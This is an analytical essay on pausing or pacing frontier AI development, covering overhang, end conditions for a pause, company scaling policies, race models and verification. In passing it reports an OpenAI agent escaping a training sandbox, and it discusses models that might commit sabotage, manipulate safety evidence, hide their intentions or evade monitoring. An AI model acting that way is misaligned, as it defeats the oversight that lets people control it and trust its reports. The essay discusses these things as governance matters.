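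The size of the jump depends on what continues. Suppose companies stop large training runs for two years while their computing power grows by 180% a year. They end with nearly eight times as much. If research also continued and algorithms still became six times more efficient each year, a company's first new run could have about 280 times the effective compute of its last one. A pause that stopped the research as well would leave only the factor of eight. (The larger figure is probably too high, since researchers need some large runs to find out which methods work at scale.)

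AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if the limit ends suddenly or people evade it, and if progress can then catch up with where it would have been. A government could avoid a sudden end by raising the limit in steps. Whether progress can catch up is uncertain, because a company may need time to learn how to use a much larger computer, and some discoveries depend on experience with earlier models.

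Even if overhang let progress catch up completely after a pause, people would still have had extra time before the dangerous capabilities arrived. But much of that time would have come before the models most worth studying existed.

Compute caps also leave an overhang, because developers could move chips from serving customers back to research as soon as the cap ended. The AI Futures Project calls such unused capacity "dry tinder" and worries about it most in a long international agreement, where chips accumulated over years could cause a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed.

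### Waiting until the last moment

If safety research works best on advanced models, and a pause can last only a limited time, it seems better to save the pause until just before AI becomes dangerous. Astral Codex Ten calls this a "surgical pause". If the leading country were about to build dangerous AI and its rival were two years behind, the leader would pause for just under two years, and its researchers would spend all of that time on the most informative models available. Bostrom's plan to move quickly and then pause before launch follows the same reasoning.

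It is hard to know when to pause because forecasts can change a lot within months. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the AI Futures Project, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. By November, after METR's findings about Anthropic, he and his colleagues all expected one in 2027. A government that had planned in August to pause in late 2028 would have been more than a year late by the new forecast.

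Waiting also assumes that people will be able to stop when the time comes. In its August proposal, the AI Futures Project warns that a government might change its mind, or that more dangerous capabilities might already exist by the time everyone agrees AI can do all of a company's coding. The project's members were confident that aggressive pacing should begin around that point, but disagreed about whether it should begin now. They all wanted to try a moderate version immediately so that companies and officials could learn how to do it.

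*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes that, instead of a single pause, governments impose adjustable limits on research compute, tighten them as models become more capable, and tax deployment of the most capable models. This would avoid the timing problem because nobody would have to identify the exact moment of danger. Governments could tighten a slightly loose limit the next month, whereas a pause that ended too early would have used up much of the political support for another.

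### How far to trust the numbers

The modelled delays look more precise than they are. In August the forecasters wrote that their older method, based on time horizons, had "huge weaknesses". One is that no one knows which time horizon corresponds to full automation of coding. In November they warned that their hastily published update might contain errors, though they doubted these would change the main conclusions. IFP, a think tank, finds evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research, but considers it much less clear how much this will speed up progress in capabilities.

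One doubtful assumption is that AI will soon get good at judging which research is worth doing. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) divides this skill into two parts. The first is predicting whether an improvement in a small experiment will carry over to a large one, which a company can check and train for. The second is knowing whether the measured improvement is worth anything in real use, which is much harder to check. If AI improves at the second as fast as the AI Futures Project assumes for research judgement in general, it can automate nearly all white-collar work by June 2027. If it improves at a sixth of that rate, the date moves to February 2029, and this 20-month difference is larger than any delay in the table.

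*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) instead assumes that algorithms improve because companies invest in compute, and that software alone can't produce a runaway acceleration. Time horizons then grow in proportion to the growth of compute. If that growth slows as OpenAI projected, AI would take seven years longer to reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks. If this model is closer to the truth, limiting compute would slow AI far more than the AI Futures Project's figures suggest.

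Tadepalli's analysis supports the same conclusion. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, but AI's share falls below half once Tadepalli counts the effect of extra chips separately. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more chips to test their extra ideas. In the equation above, doubling labour alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.46, and doubling compute as well raises that to 2.

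If chips matter more than the AI Futures Project assumes, and AI researchers matter less, a compute cap would slow progress more than its model predicts, and a waiting period would slow it less. But companies would also lose little by using slightly older models during the wait. The AI Futures Project points out that people who don't expect a runaway acceleration therefore have less reason to oppose a waiting period.

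## What would have to be shown before a pause ended?

Most people who want a pause want it to last until experts write safety protocols, a government passes a law, or scientists agree that the work is safe. The condition for ending a pause can matter as much as the choice of what to halt. If it is too easy to meet, companies will resume within months and the danger will be the same as before, while a condition that nobody can meet makes the pause a ban.

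A condition also needs a judge, and a rule for what happens if the judges disagree. Most of the proposals have neither.

### The usual conditions

The 2023 open letter asked for shared safety protocols that would ensure systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Labs and outside experts could certainly write some protocols in six months, so a pause that lasted only until the protocols existed might be short. Meeting the letter's standard is much harder, and a pause that required it might go on for decades.

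An analysis of AI's impact is also easy to produce, and whoever commissions it chooses the questions. If the condition is only that someone completes the analysis, the pause ends whatever the findings are. US environmental law works roughly like this, since federal agencies must study a project's effects but may approve it even if the effects are bad. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also describes the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Researchers could spend a development pause studying how existing models affect jobs and crime, but they would still have to guess what a stronger model would do. An impact analysis suits a release pause better, because the model already exists and people can try it out on a small scale.

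If a pause ends once regulation is in force, legislators decide when that happens, and everyone can see whether they have passed a law and it has taken effect. But the law might be weak, and companies eager to resume would have a reason to lobby for a weak one. It might also take years, as with the delays to the EU's AI Act. If a pause had depended on the Act's delayed requirements, it would have lasted longer, or legislators might have brought them into force before anyone was ready.

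The 2025 superintelligence statement requires broad scientific consensus and strong public support, but doesn't specify which scientists count or how many must agree. Experts still disagree about whether there is a serious danger, so a committee's verdict could depend mostly on who appoints it. Public support is easier to measure in one country than worldwide. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds polling that suggests support for limits in the United States and Britain, but little data from most other countries.

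More specific tests are easier to judge, but a model could pass one and still be dangerous. Finke describes an experiment in which developers gave testers a fixed time to make a protected model produce harmful output. In a total of 3,000 hours, no tester succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did it within five days. A government could instead demand mathematical proof that a system won't cause harm, but many AI developers think this is impossible in practice.

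### Ending an international agreement

Finke also looked at how existing treaties on weapons and the environment end. None of them sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly explain how a country can leave early.

Finke imagines an agreement between the NATO countries and China to limit the computing power that developers may use to train a model. The parties could raise the limit in steps. Finke grades several conditions for each increase, and gives most weight to whether the condition tracks the real danger. The table shows some of the grades and the main weakness of each condition.

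| Condition for raising the limit | Does it track the danger? | Is it clear when to raise it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period ends | Low | High | Developers can prepare to speed up as soon as it ends |
| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Someone who wants to keep the limit could cause an incident |
| Countries set up a joint global AI project | Medium | High | Governments may not want to create anything so powerful |
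| Safety research and society's defences have advanced enough | High | Medium | Governments may disagree with the experts |

The medium grade for an absence of incidents seems generous because, as Finke acknowledges, a good record under the limit is weak evidence about what would happen without it. A strict requirement of no incidents would also never be met, since one database counted 370 AI incidents in 2025.

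Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new international organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the governments couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke's model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members first committed to research and left binding measures for later, although Finke would impose the limits at once.

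A country could also withdraw with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. The fastest-built frontier data centre took about that long to construct, so a member could leave and resume large training runs before a new competitor outside the agreement was ready.

This is a sensible way to start an agreement before anyone knows how it should end. But a government that wanted to resume could reject every proposed condition for five years and then refuse the extension. Finke suggests that a smaller group of countries could approve the conditions, but countries outside that group might then be less willing to sign.

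### Making companies show that a model is safe

A government could hold back each model until its developer shows that its safeguards are adequate, rather than halting everyone until a single condition is met. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends something like this for the whole industry. For instance, before relying heavily on a model that might be capable of sabotage, a developer should make "a strong argument" that the model won't commit sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. The developer could support this argument with tests showing that the model can't do this unnoticed, close monitoring of the model's work, and evidence that the model has no tendency to deceive. Once AI does much of the research behind the argument, the developer must also consider whether a model has manipulated the evidence.

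Anthropic thinks third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are good enough, because developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good risk assessment. It admits it can't yet specify in detail which tests would settle whether an argument is good enough.

Amodei wants the government to have the final say over whether a frontier model is released. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares these models to airplanes, which must pass technical tests before they can fly passengers. An approved third party would test each model above a computing power threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release, with safeguards against political favouritism. His November outline extends this power to internal training and use.

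How strict the requirement would be depends on whether developers must prove a model safe or the government must prove it dangerous. Amodei writes that the government should block models that fail to meet high standards of safety, but also that it should be able to block those it finds to "present unacceptable risks". Unclear evidence, which will be common given the current state of testing, would block a model under the first rule but not under the second.

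Lifland expects contested decisions but supports giving the government this power, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. Approval would also not end a company's responsibility. Amodei, quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), says that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with every rule. That would give them a reason to look for dangers the testers had missed.

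The AI Futures Project argues against making progress depend on safety assessments, at least for now. The main reason given in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Assessors would have to rely on loose judgement under heavy pressure to let development continue. Westover expects them to approve dangerous models, so companies would go on much as before but with official approval. Loose standards would also make it easy for a regulator to favour some companies over others.

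Even perfect assessments would leave some problems, in Westover's view:

- Thieves could steal a company's research methods before it had built any dangerous model.
- Companies would have less reason to run tests in which a model might misbehave, because a bad result could stop their work.
- Other countries may not believe a promise to stop later, whereas a company that slows down now shows that it is serious.
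- Stopping only when a model becomes dangerous leaves no margin for error. Westover compares this to braking at the edge of a cliff.

Westover also mentions the opposite danger, that assessors could hold companies back for too long and let an adversary build powerful AI first.

The AI Futures Project would rather restrict AI research immediately, with compute caps or long waiting periods, and develop a science of risk assessment in the meantime. That still requires deciding when to lift the restrictions. Westover wants an international ban to last until there is a science of building powerful AI safely, and someone will have to judge when that science is good enough. But if the experts disagreed, AI development would stay slow until they settled it, whereas with case-by-case approval and the pressures Westover describes, it would probably stay fast.

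### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that keeping people in control is a reason both to limit superintelligence and to keep building AI. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

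According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Altman and Brockman did not say where to set the limit, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

They suggest perplexity as a yardstick. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for it a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He thinks a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict a huge amount of data, and that most other methods only put that intelligence to use. He published OpenAI's own measurements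 so that companies could begin to compare their progress.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the data and calls pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity, an excellent research tool, but thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

First, a limit on loss doesn't account for what a model learns from reinforcement learning after pretraining. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives Kaplan's figures in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

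Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily cheat by changing the training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that could never produce the letter Z would assign zero probability to every text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Anyone would notice this trick, but auditors would have to read a company's code and training data to catch subtler ones.

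Third, a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Kaplan also raises the problem that companies could use the time to find better training methods.

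Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some evidence of how much progress would continue under such a limit. It estimates that open-weight models with the same perplexity have improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If the same were true of the leading companies, a year's worth of progress would take about 23 months under a cap. It might not be, because companies under a cap would put far more effort into later training. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through such training. They would still welcome the limit if a reasonable third party enforced it, and would also like to restrict improvements in pretraining methods.

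Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures would show much better when a company was approaching a limit. But even a perfect measure of capability wouldn't establish when to raise the limit. Pachocki would raise it once people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a certain milestone, but nobody has defined that milestone. Of the measures under discussion, a model's ability to evade monitoring comes closest to what a definition would need.

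### Companies' own promises to stop

Anthropic's first scaling policy, from September 2023, made the clearest promise of this kind. PC Gamer quotes the company as saying it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the policy set out levels of capability and the safeguards Anthropic would need at each level.

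Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed the promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen. Firstpost reported that the company also blamed stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation.

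Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has a threshold for automated research. Anthropic would reach it if, for example, AI capabilities were advancing at twice the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, and AI's own research was plausibly a substantial cause. METR's estimate for October is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, which is close to that threshold. If Anthropic crosses it, the policy calls for ambitious security research, detailed monitoring and published risk reports, but not an unconditional halt.

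AI companies' safety promises have some value, although some outsiders concluded that they had none. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. OpenAI's safety framework led it to slow work on Astra in August. In September, by its own account, the company suspended both training and tests of its strongest models because an agent had got out of a training sandbox. Anthropic delayed pretraining in November, although it no longer had a policy requiring it to pause.

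But these halts were limited, and the companies decided when to end them. Anthropic dropped its promise of an open-ended halt before it ever had to keep it. Amodei's remaining promise, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, is even harder to enforce because it depends only on what the company believes. Anthropic also has commitments that apply only when it is confident that its competitors are following the same recommendations, which requires some way of checking.

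### Could a pause become permanent?

Some people fear that a pause would never end. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, but other moratoriums have led to lasting restrictions. A 1958 halt to nuclear tests led to a 1963 treaty that banned them above ground. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power that became part of a permanent phase-out.

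In the 2023 debate on pausing, one opponent of a long halt argued that it could become hard to end. If governments demand proof that a new system is safe, developers may be unable to supply it for decades, because a model might hide its intentions even from people who study it closely. Meanwhile, the potential for a sudden jump in capabilities once training resumes, known as overhang, would grow, so ending the pause would look more dangerous each year. People who oppose AI for other reasons, such as fear for their jobs, would also defend the pause. As training became cheaper, preventing people from doing it in secret would require increasingly intrusive surveillance and perhaps even a world government.

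wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, gives a financial version of the argument. Recent progress has depended on a huge wave of investment, which would be hard to restart once investors lost confidence. After a pause, AI would advance only as fast as computer chips improved.

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, KatjaGrace (2026) thinks there is little risk that a pause would last for an extremely long time. If AI is as valuable as its supporters say, people won't forget about it, and there is little reason to think today's society will decide better than a later one. She also thinks stopping too much would be far less harmful than stopping too little, since a later government could end a pause but extinction is permanent.

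This seems right about a pause that lasts forever, but a needless twenty-year delay would still greatly harm people alive today. The investment argument is weaker against proposals such as Hendrycks's, because companies could keep selling their existing models and would still have money for research when the pause ended. The surveillance argument partly undermines itself, since countries that disliked the surveillance would have a strong reason to end the pause. The problem of proof is more serious, because a government that requires certainty about safety before it lifts a pause has probably chosen an indefinite ban, even if it intended a short pause.

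An expiry date would help, but it would let those who want to resume development end the pause by preventing governments from agreeing to renew it. If the pause instead lasted until governments agreed to lift it, those who want to keep it could block that agreement. One compromise would be to raise the limit on AI development slightly each year by default, and let an independent agency block an increase if it found a specific danger. The agency would still have to make difficult judgements, but a single mistake would be smaller and easier to correct.

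## Would rivals overtake whoever paused, and could anyone check?

The most common objection to a pause is that it would stop only those who agree to it. If one AI company stops, its competitors can carry on and take its customers, and if the United States stops, China can carry on. The danger would remain, and the least careful developers would take the lead.

The objection that rivals would overtake whoever paused is easier to answer for companies than for countries. A government can order all the AI companies in its country to stop at the same time, so none falls behind another. But no authority can give that order to both the United States and China, so each would need good reason to believe that the other had stopped.

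### The race as a game

Suppose two rivals each decide whether to pause or race, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows one rival's payoff, and the other's is the same with the roles reversed.

| | The other pauses | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | *T* | 1 |

If *T* is 4, each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they could get by pausing together. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and people who call a pause impossible usually have something like it in mind.

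If *T* is 2, the best choice depends on what the other will do. Let *p* be the chance that the other pauses. Pausing is then worth $3p$ on average, and racing is worth $2p + (1-p) = 1+p$. Pausing pays when

$$3p > 1+p, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

In this version, neither side wants to cheat on a pause that it expects the other to keep, so they only need enough confidence in each other. When *T* is 4, an agreement also has to reduce the gain from cheating, for example by making it likely that the other side will notice in time to respond.

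The dispute is over which game describes AI. *T* is high if the winner of the race gains a lasting advantage and keeps control of its AI. It is low if the winner would probably lose control, because a disaster would then hurt both sides. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that President Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins". His remark assumes a high *T*.

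### When a moratorium serves a country's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, derive the payoffs from assumptions about superintelligence. Two states each race or pause. If the first state to build superintelligence keeps control of it, that state gets 1 and the other gets $1-W$, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both get $-C$. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control, a figure loosely drawn from expert surveys, while a winner that paused has none.

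In a winner-takes-all contest ($W=1$) between two equally capable states, with little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, a state that races while the other pauses wins about 82% of the time. The table gives each state's average payoff for three values of *C*.

| Cost of catastrophe, *C* | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
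| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Racing, always |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.03 | −0.19 | Pausing, if the other is at least 48% likely to pause |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Pausing, always |

The first row shows the prisoner's dilemma, and the second shows the game with a low *T*. A joint pause becomes stable once *C* exceeds about 1.6, and pausing alone becomes worthwhile once *C* exceeds about 8.9.

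A threshold of 1.6 is not high. Losing the race safely is worth 0, so catastrophe has to be just 1.6 times as far below losing as winning is above it. Anyone who takes "catastrophe" to mean extinction would probably choose a much larger number. The result depends more on the 15% risk from racing. If that risk were only 2% and racing gave the same head start, *C* would have to exceed about 18 for a joint pause to be stable.

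In the model, the country behind is also harder to persuade to pause than the leader. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both raced or both paused. The leader then prefers to pause, whatever its rival does, once *C* passes about 1.4. The follower keeps racing until *C* passes 3.6, because the leader's pause gives it a chance to overtake. More uncertainty about the technology makes a pause more attractive to both, since neither can be confident of winning a race.

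The model favours a pause by assuming that pausing removes all the risk and that a state that pauses can still build superintelligence first. It also includes only two states, and Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more would leave less room for a moratorium. Each state decides only once, so the model can't show whether a pause would last. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

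Those who argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful cite open letters, polls, safety summits and new government safety institutes. But most of this evidence comes from the United States and its allies, so it doesn't show how China's leaders weigh the risk.

### How long could the leader stop alone?

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months. Both estimates are judgements, and the size of the lead depends on what one measures. Castillo and Chan report that Chinese models are often cheaper to use than American ones and, by some measures, just as capable.

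A six-month lead might allow a longer pause than six months. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that a follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. When the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of things to learn. If *u* is the ratio of borrowed progress to the follower's own progress when the leader stops, then

$$\frac{\text{time to catch up}}{\text{original lead}} = \frac{(1+u)\ln(1+u)}{u}$$

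If the follower borrows four-fifths of its progress, *u* is 4 and the ratio is about 2, so a six-month lead allows a pause of about 12 months. If the follower borrows nothing, the same lead allows only a six-month pause. Nobody has measured the borrowed share. Gan inferred it from the AI Futures Project's guess that China would need about a year to catch up.

In this model, a lone 12-month pause spent on safety research cuts the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%. A joint pause of the same length cuts it to 27%. But joint pauses can last longer, and one of 24 months would cut the risk to 7%. These figures assume that the first country to finish developing its AI ends the danger from the other one. If the danger continues until both have finished, the risk after a 24-month joint pause is still 79%.

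Slowing down unilaterally can be worse than racing. Gan tests a waiting period that reduces the risk from the leader's own AI from 75% to 68%, but raises the global risk from 80% to 87%. The waiting period delays the leader mostly near the end of the race, when the follower can catch up using very capable and less safe systems. A research compute cap spreads the delay more evenly. If the leader uses 5% of its computing power for capabilities research, 25% for safety research and the rest for customers, the global risk falls to 41%. The numbers are illustrative, but they are a reason to prefer caps to waiting periods if China keeps racing.

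The leader could also try to slow the follower. In the model, halving how fast the follower learns from the leader adds almost three months to the follower's catch-up time, while cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter adds a month and a half. Better protection of research secrets might therefore delay the follower longer than chip restrictions, though Gan doesn't model the cost of either.

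### Offers to pause if others do

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that leading AI companies develop a coordinated way to slow or pause AI development. The system would let companies verify that rivals around the world had stopped, so that nobody could secretly use the slowdown to get ahead. Anthropic said its research institute would help build the system but gave few details, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. A day before the proposal, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, must set the rules.

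In his September essay, Amodei called for global pacing but also made requests that Beijing was bound to resent. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI.

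Amodei's plan is for the United States to keep its lead over China while both countries slow down together. Combining the two makes some sense, because a longer lead gives the United States more time to slow down safely. But the Chinese government may see the plan as a request that China stay behind.

In December Amodei said that if there were a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China", then "we should do it". He thought such a pause was very unlikely, especially one that lasted long, but he also thought people should try, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). A week earlier he had called pausing both infeasible and undesirable, so he now seems to object to a global pause mainly because he thinks it is infeasible. He still warned against the United States delaying alone, as Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic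 CEO backs AI pause on one condition*.

On 8 December 2026, a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese government whether it would agree to a coordinated slowdown. Spokesperson Mao Ning did not say yes or no, but called for prompt safeguards to prevent AI "from getting out of control" and for a global framework built through the United Nations and other international bodies (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on December 8, 2026*, 2026). The next day, another reporter asked about news that the CIA was helping American AI companies keep their lead. Mao said China was "gravely concerned" and accused American intelligence agencies of stealing trade secrets (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on December 9, 2026*, 2026).

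The United States and China have agreed on much less than a pause. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. The US treasury secretary said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Neither government has publicly offered to limit training, and Trump has rejected calls for a pause because he thinks it would give China an edge.

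### Why companies can't just agree to stop

Competition law makes it risky for American AI companies to agree among themselves to pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by the leading companies to delay better products looks a lot like a cartel, even if they want to prevent a disaster. European law is more explicit. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", though it allows exceptions for agreements that benefit consumers.

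Good intentions are a weak defence for companies that agree not to compete. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. It held that companies can't justify an agreement not to compete by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. There is good reason for suspicion, because an agreement to hold back a technology can protect the public or the companies, and an outsider may struggle to tell which. In 1969 the US government sued the big carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and the carmakers settled.

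Companies have legally safer options. Each can pause by itself, and they can jointly ask the government for a law, as the staff who signed "Pacing the Frontier" did. Agreeing on safety standards is probably also less risky than agreeing to limit the speed of development. US officials can say they don't intend to challenge a particular agreement, but that wouldn't stop customers or competitors from suing for triple damages. Congress could remove the legal risk by exempting a pause from competition law, or by ordering one itself. No court has ruled on an AI pause, so a company's lawyers would have to guess at the legal risk.

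For companies under one government, the race is mostly a political problem, because a law that applies to all of them would remove both the fear of falling behind and the legal risk.

### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

Countries that paused together would need *verification*, a way to check that the others were keeping their promises. To check for large training runs, inspectors would need to know where the AI chips are and what they are being used for.

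*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because few companies can make advanced chips, while a hidden building may be hard to find. Inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure nobody removes any. This needs no new technology. Future chips could also report their own location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers in known places, but they would need strong protection against tampering.

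Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. In one method, similar to a financial audit, a data centre records its work and inspectors rerun samples of it in a facility both countries trust. They then check whether the unexplained chip time would be enough for a forbidden training run.

Another method is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together usually need to exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that serve customers mostly receive and send text. Slow connections would let a company keep selling its existing models but make it much harder to combine many groups of chips for a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building, but not to the company's code. This method would suit Hendrycks's proposal.

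Slow connections would do less to stop reinforcement learning, because a model attempting problems uses chips in much the same way as one answering customers. As companies rely more on this kind of training, inspectors will find it harder to tell permitted from forbidden work.

Most of the technical methods for verifying a pause still need years of development. Scher and Thiergart think that physical access to data centres can often replace them, if governments want an agreement enough to accept foreign inspectors. Governments would find this hard to accept, since the same data centres may hold trade secrets or be used for military work.

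Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement of this kind. It prohibits training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, must be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect companies and universities but hardly any households. The United States and China would lead the agreement and use export controls and sanctions to bring in other countries. If those countries stayed out, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

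### Checking research

A limit on the size of training runs isn't enough for a long pause, because algorithms keep improving. If they went on becoming six times more efficient each year, a run of $10^{24}$ operations in three years' time would achieve what takes more than 200 times as many operations today. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research on algorithms as well.

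Research leaves far less evidence than a large training run. A study cited in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) found that developers used less computing power than eight H100 chips provide to create about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small.

The problem is more manageable because researchers eventually need many chips to find out which methods work at scale, and only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI.

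Scher lists 28 ways to detect or discourage forbidden research. Governments could pay whistleblowers and offer them and their families asylum. Inspectors could interview researchers, work full-time inside AI companies, or search buildings at short notice. An AI system could read a company's code and report only possible violations, so inspectors wouldn't see trade secrets.

One of the more promising methods is for inspectors to look for unfamiliar techniques in the code for every training run on the monitored chips. A secret laboratory might still discover a better algorithm, but it couldn't use it in a large declared data centre without showing it to inspectors.

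Scher guesses that a legal ban would reduce frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Even if it is right, the remaining research could matter a lot over a decade.

Checking will also become harder as AI does more of the research. A secret project now needs skilled people, who might talk or leave. Once AI can do their work, the project will need only chips and a copy of a capable model. Even governments that don't want a pause yet therefore have a good reason to build verification systems early.

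### Evaluators inside the companies

Only people inside a company can check some of its promises. An outsider can't see, for example, whether Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model in capabilities research, or what share of its computing power goes to safety.

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees the access that Amodei had promised in September. The company can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR and three other organisations, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

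These evaluators could tell whether a company was keeping a voluntary promise, and they would probably notice a major violation. But the companies invited them and can limit what they publish, which matters when the important evidence is confidential. Foreign governments would have even less reason to rely on them. China is unlikely to accept an American nonprofit's word that American companies have stopped, and the United States would probably not accept a Chinese nonprofit's word about Chinese companies. An international pause would need inspectors whom both governments helped choose.

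### Why the time to react gets shorter

A violation matters less if the other side can discover it and respond before falling behind. Gan points out that this gets harder as a pause goes on, even if everyone obeys the rules, because companies keep buying chips while their models stay the same. Someone who starts cheating in the second year therefore has more computing power, and makes faster progress, than someone who cheated on the first day.

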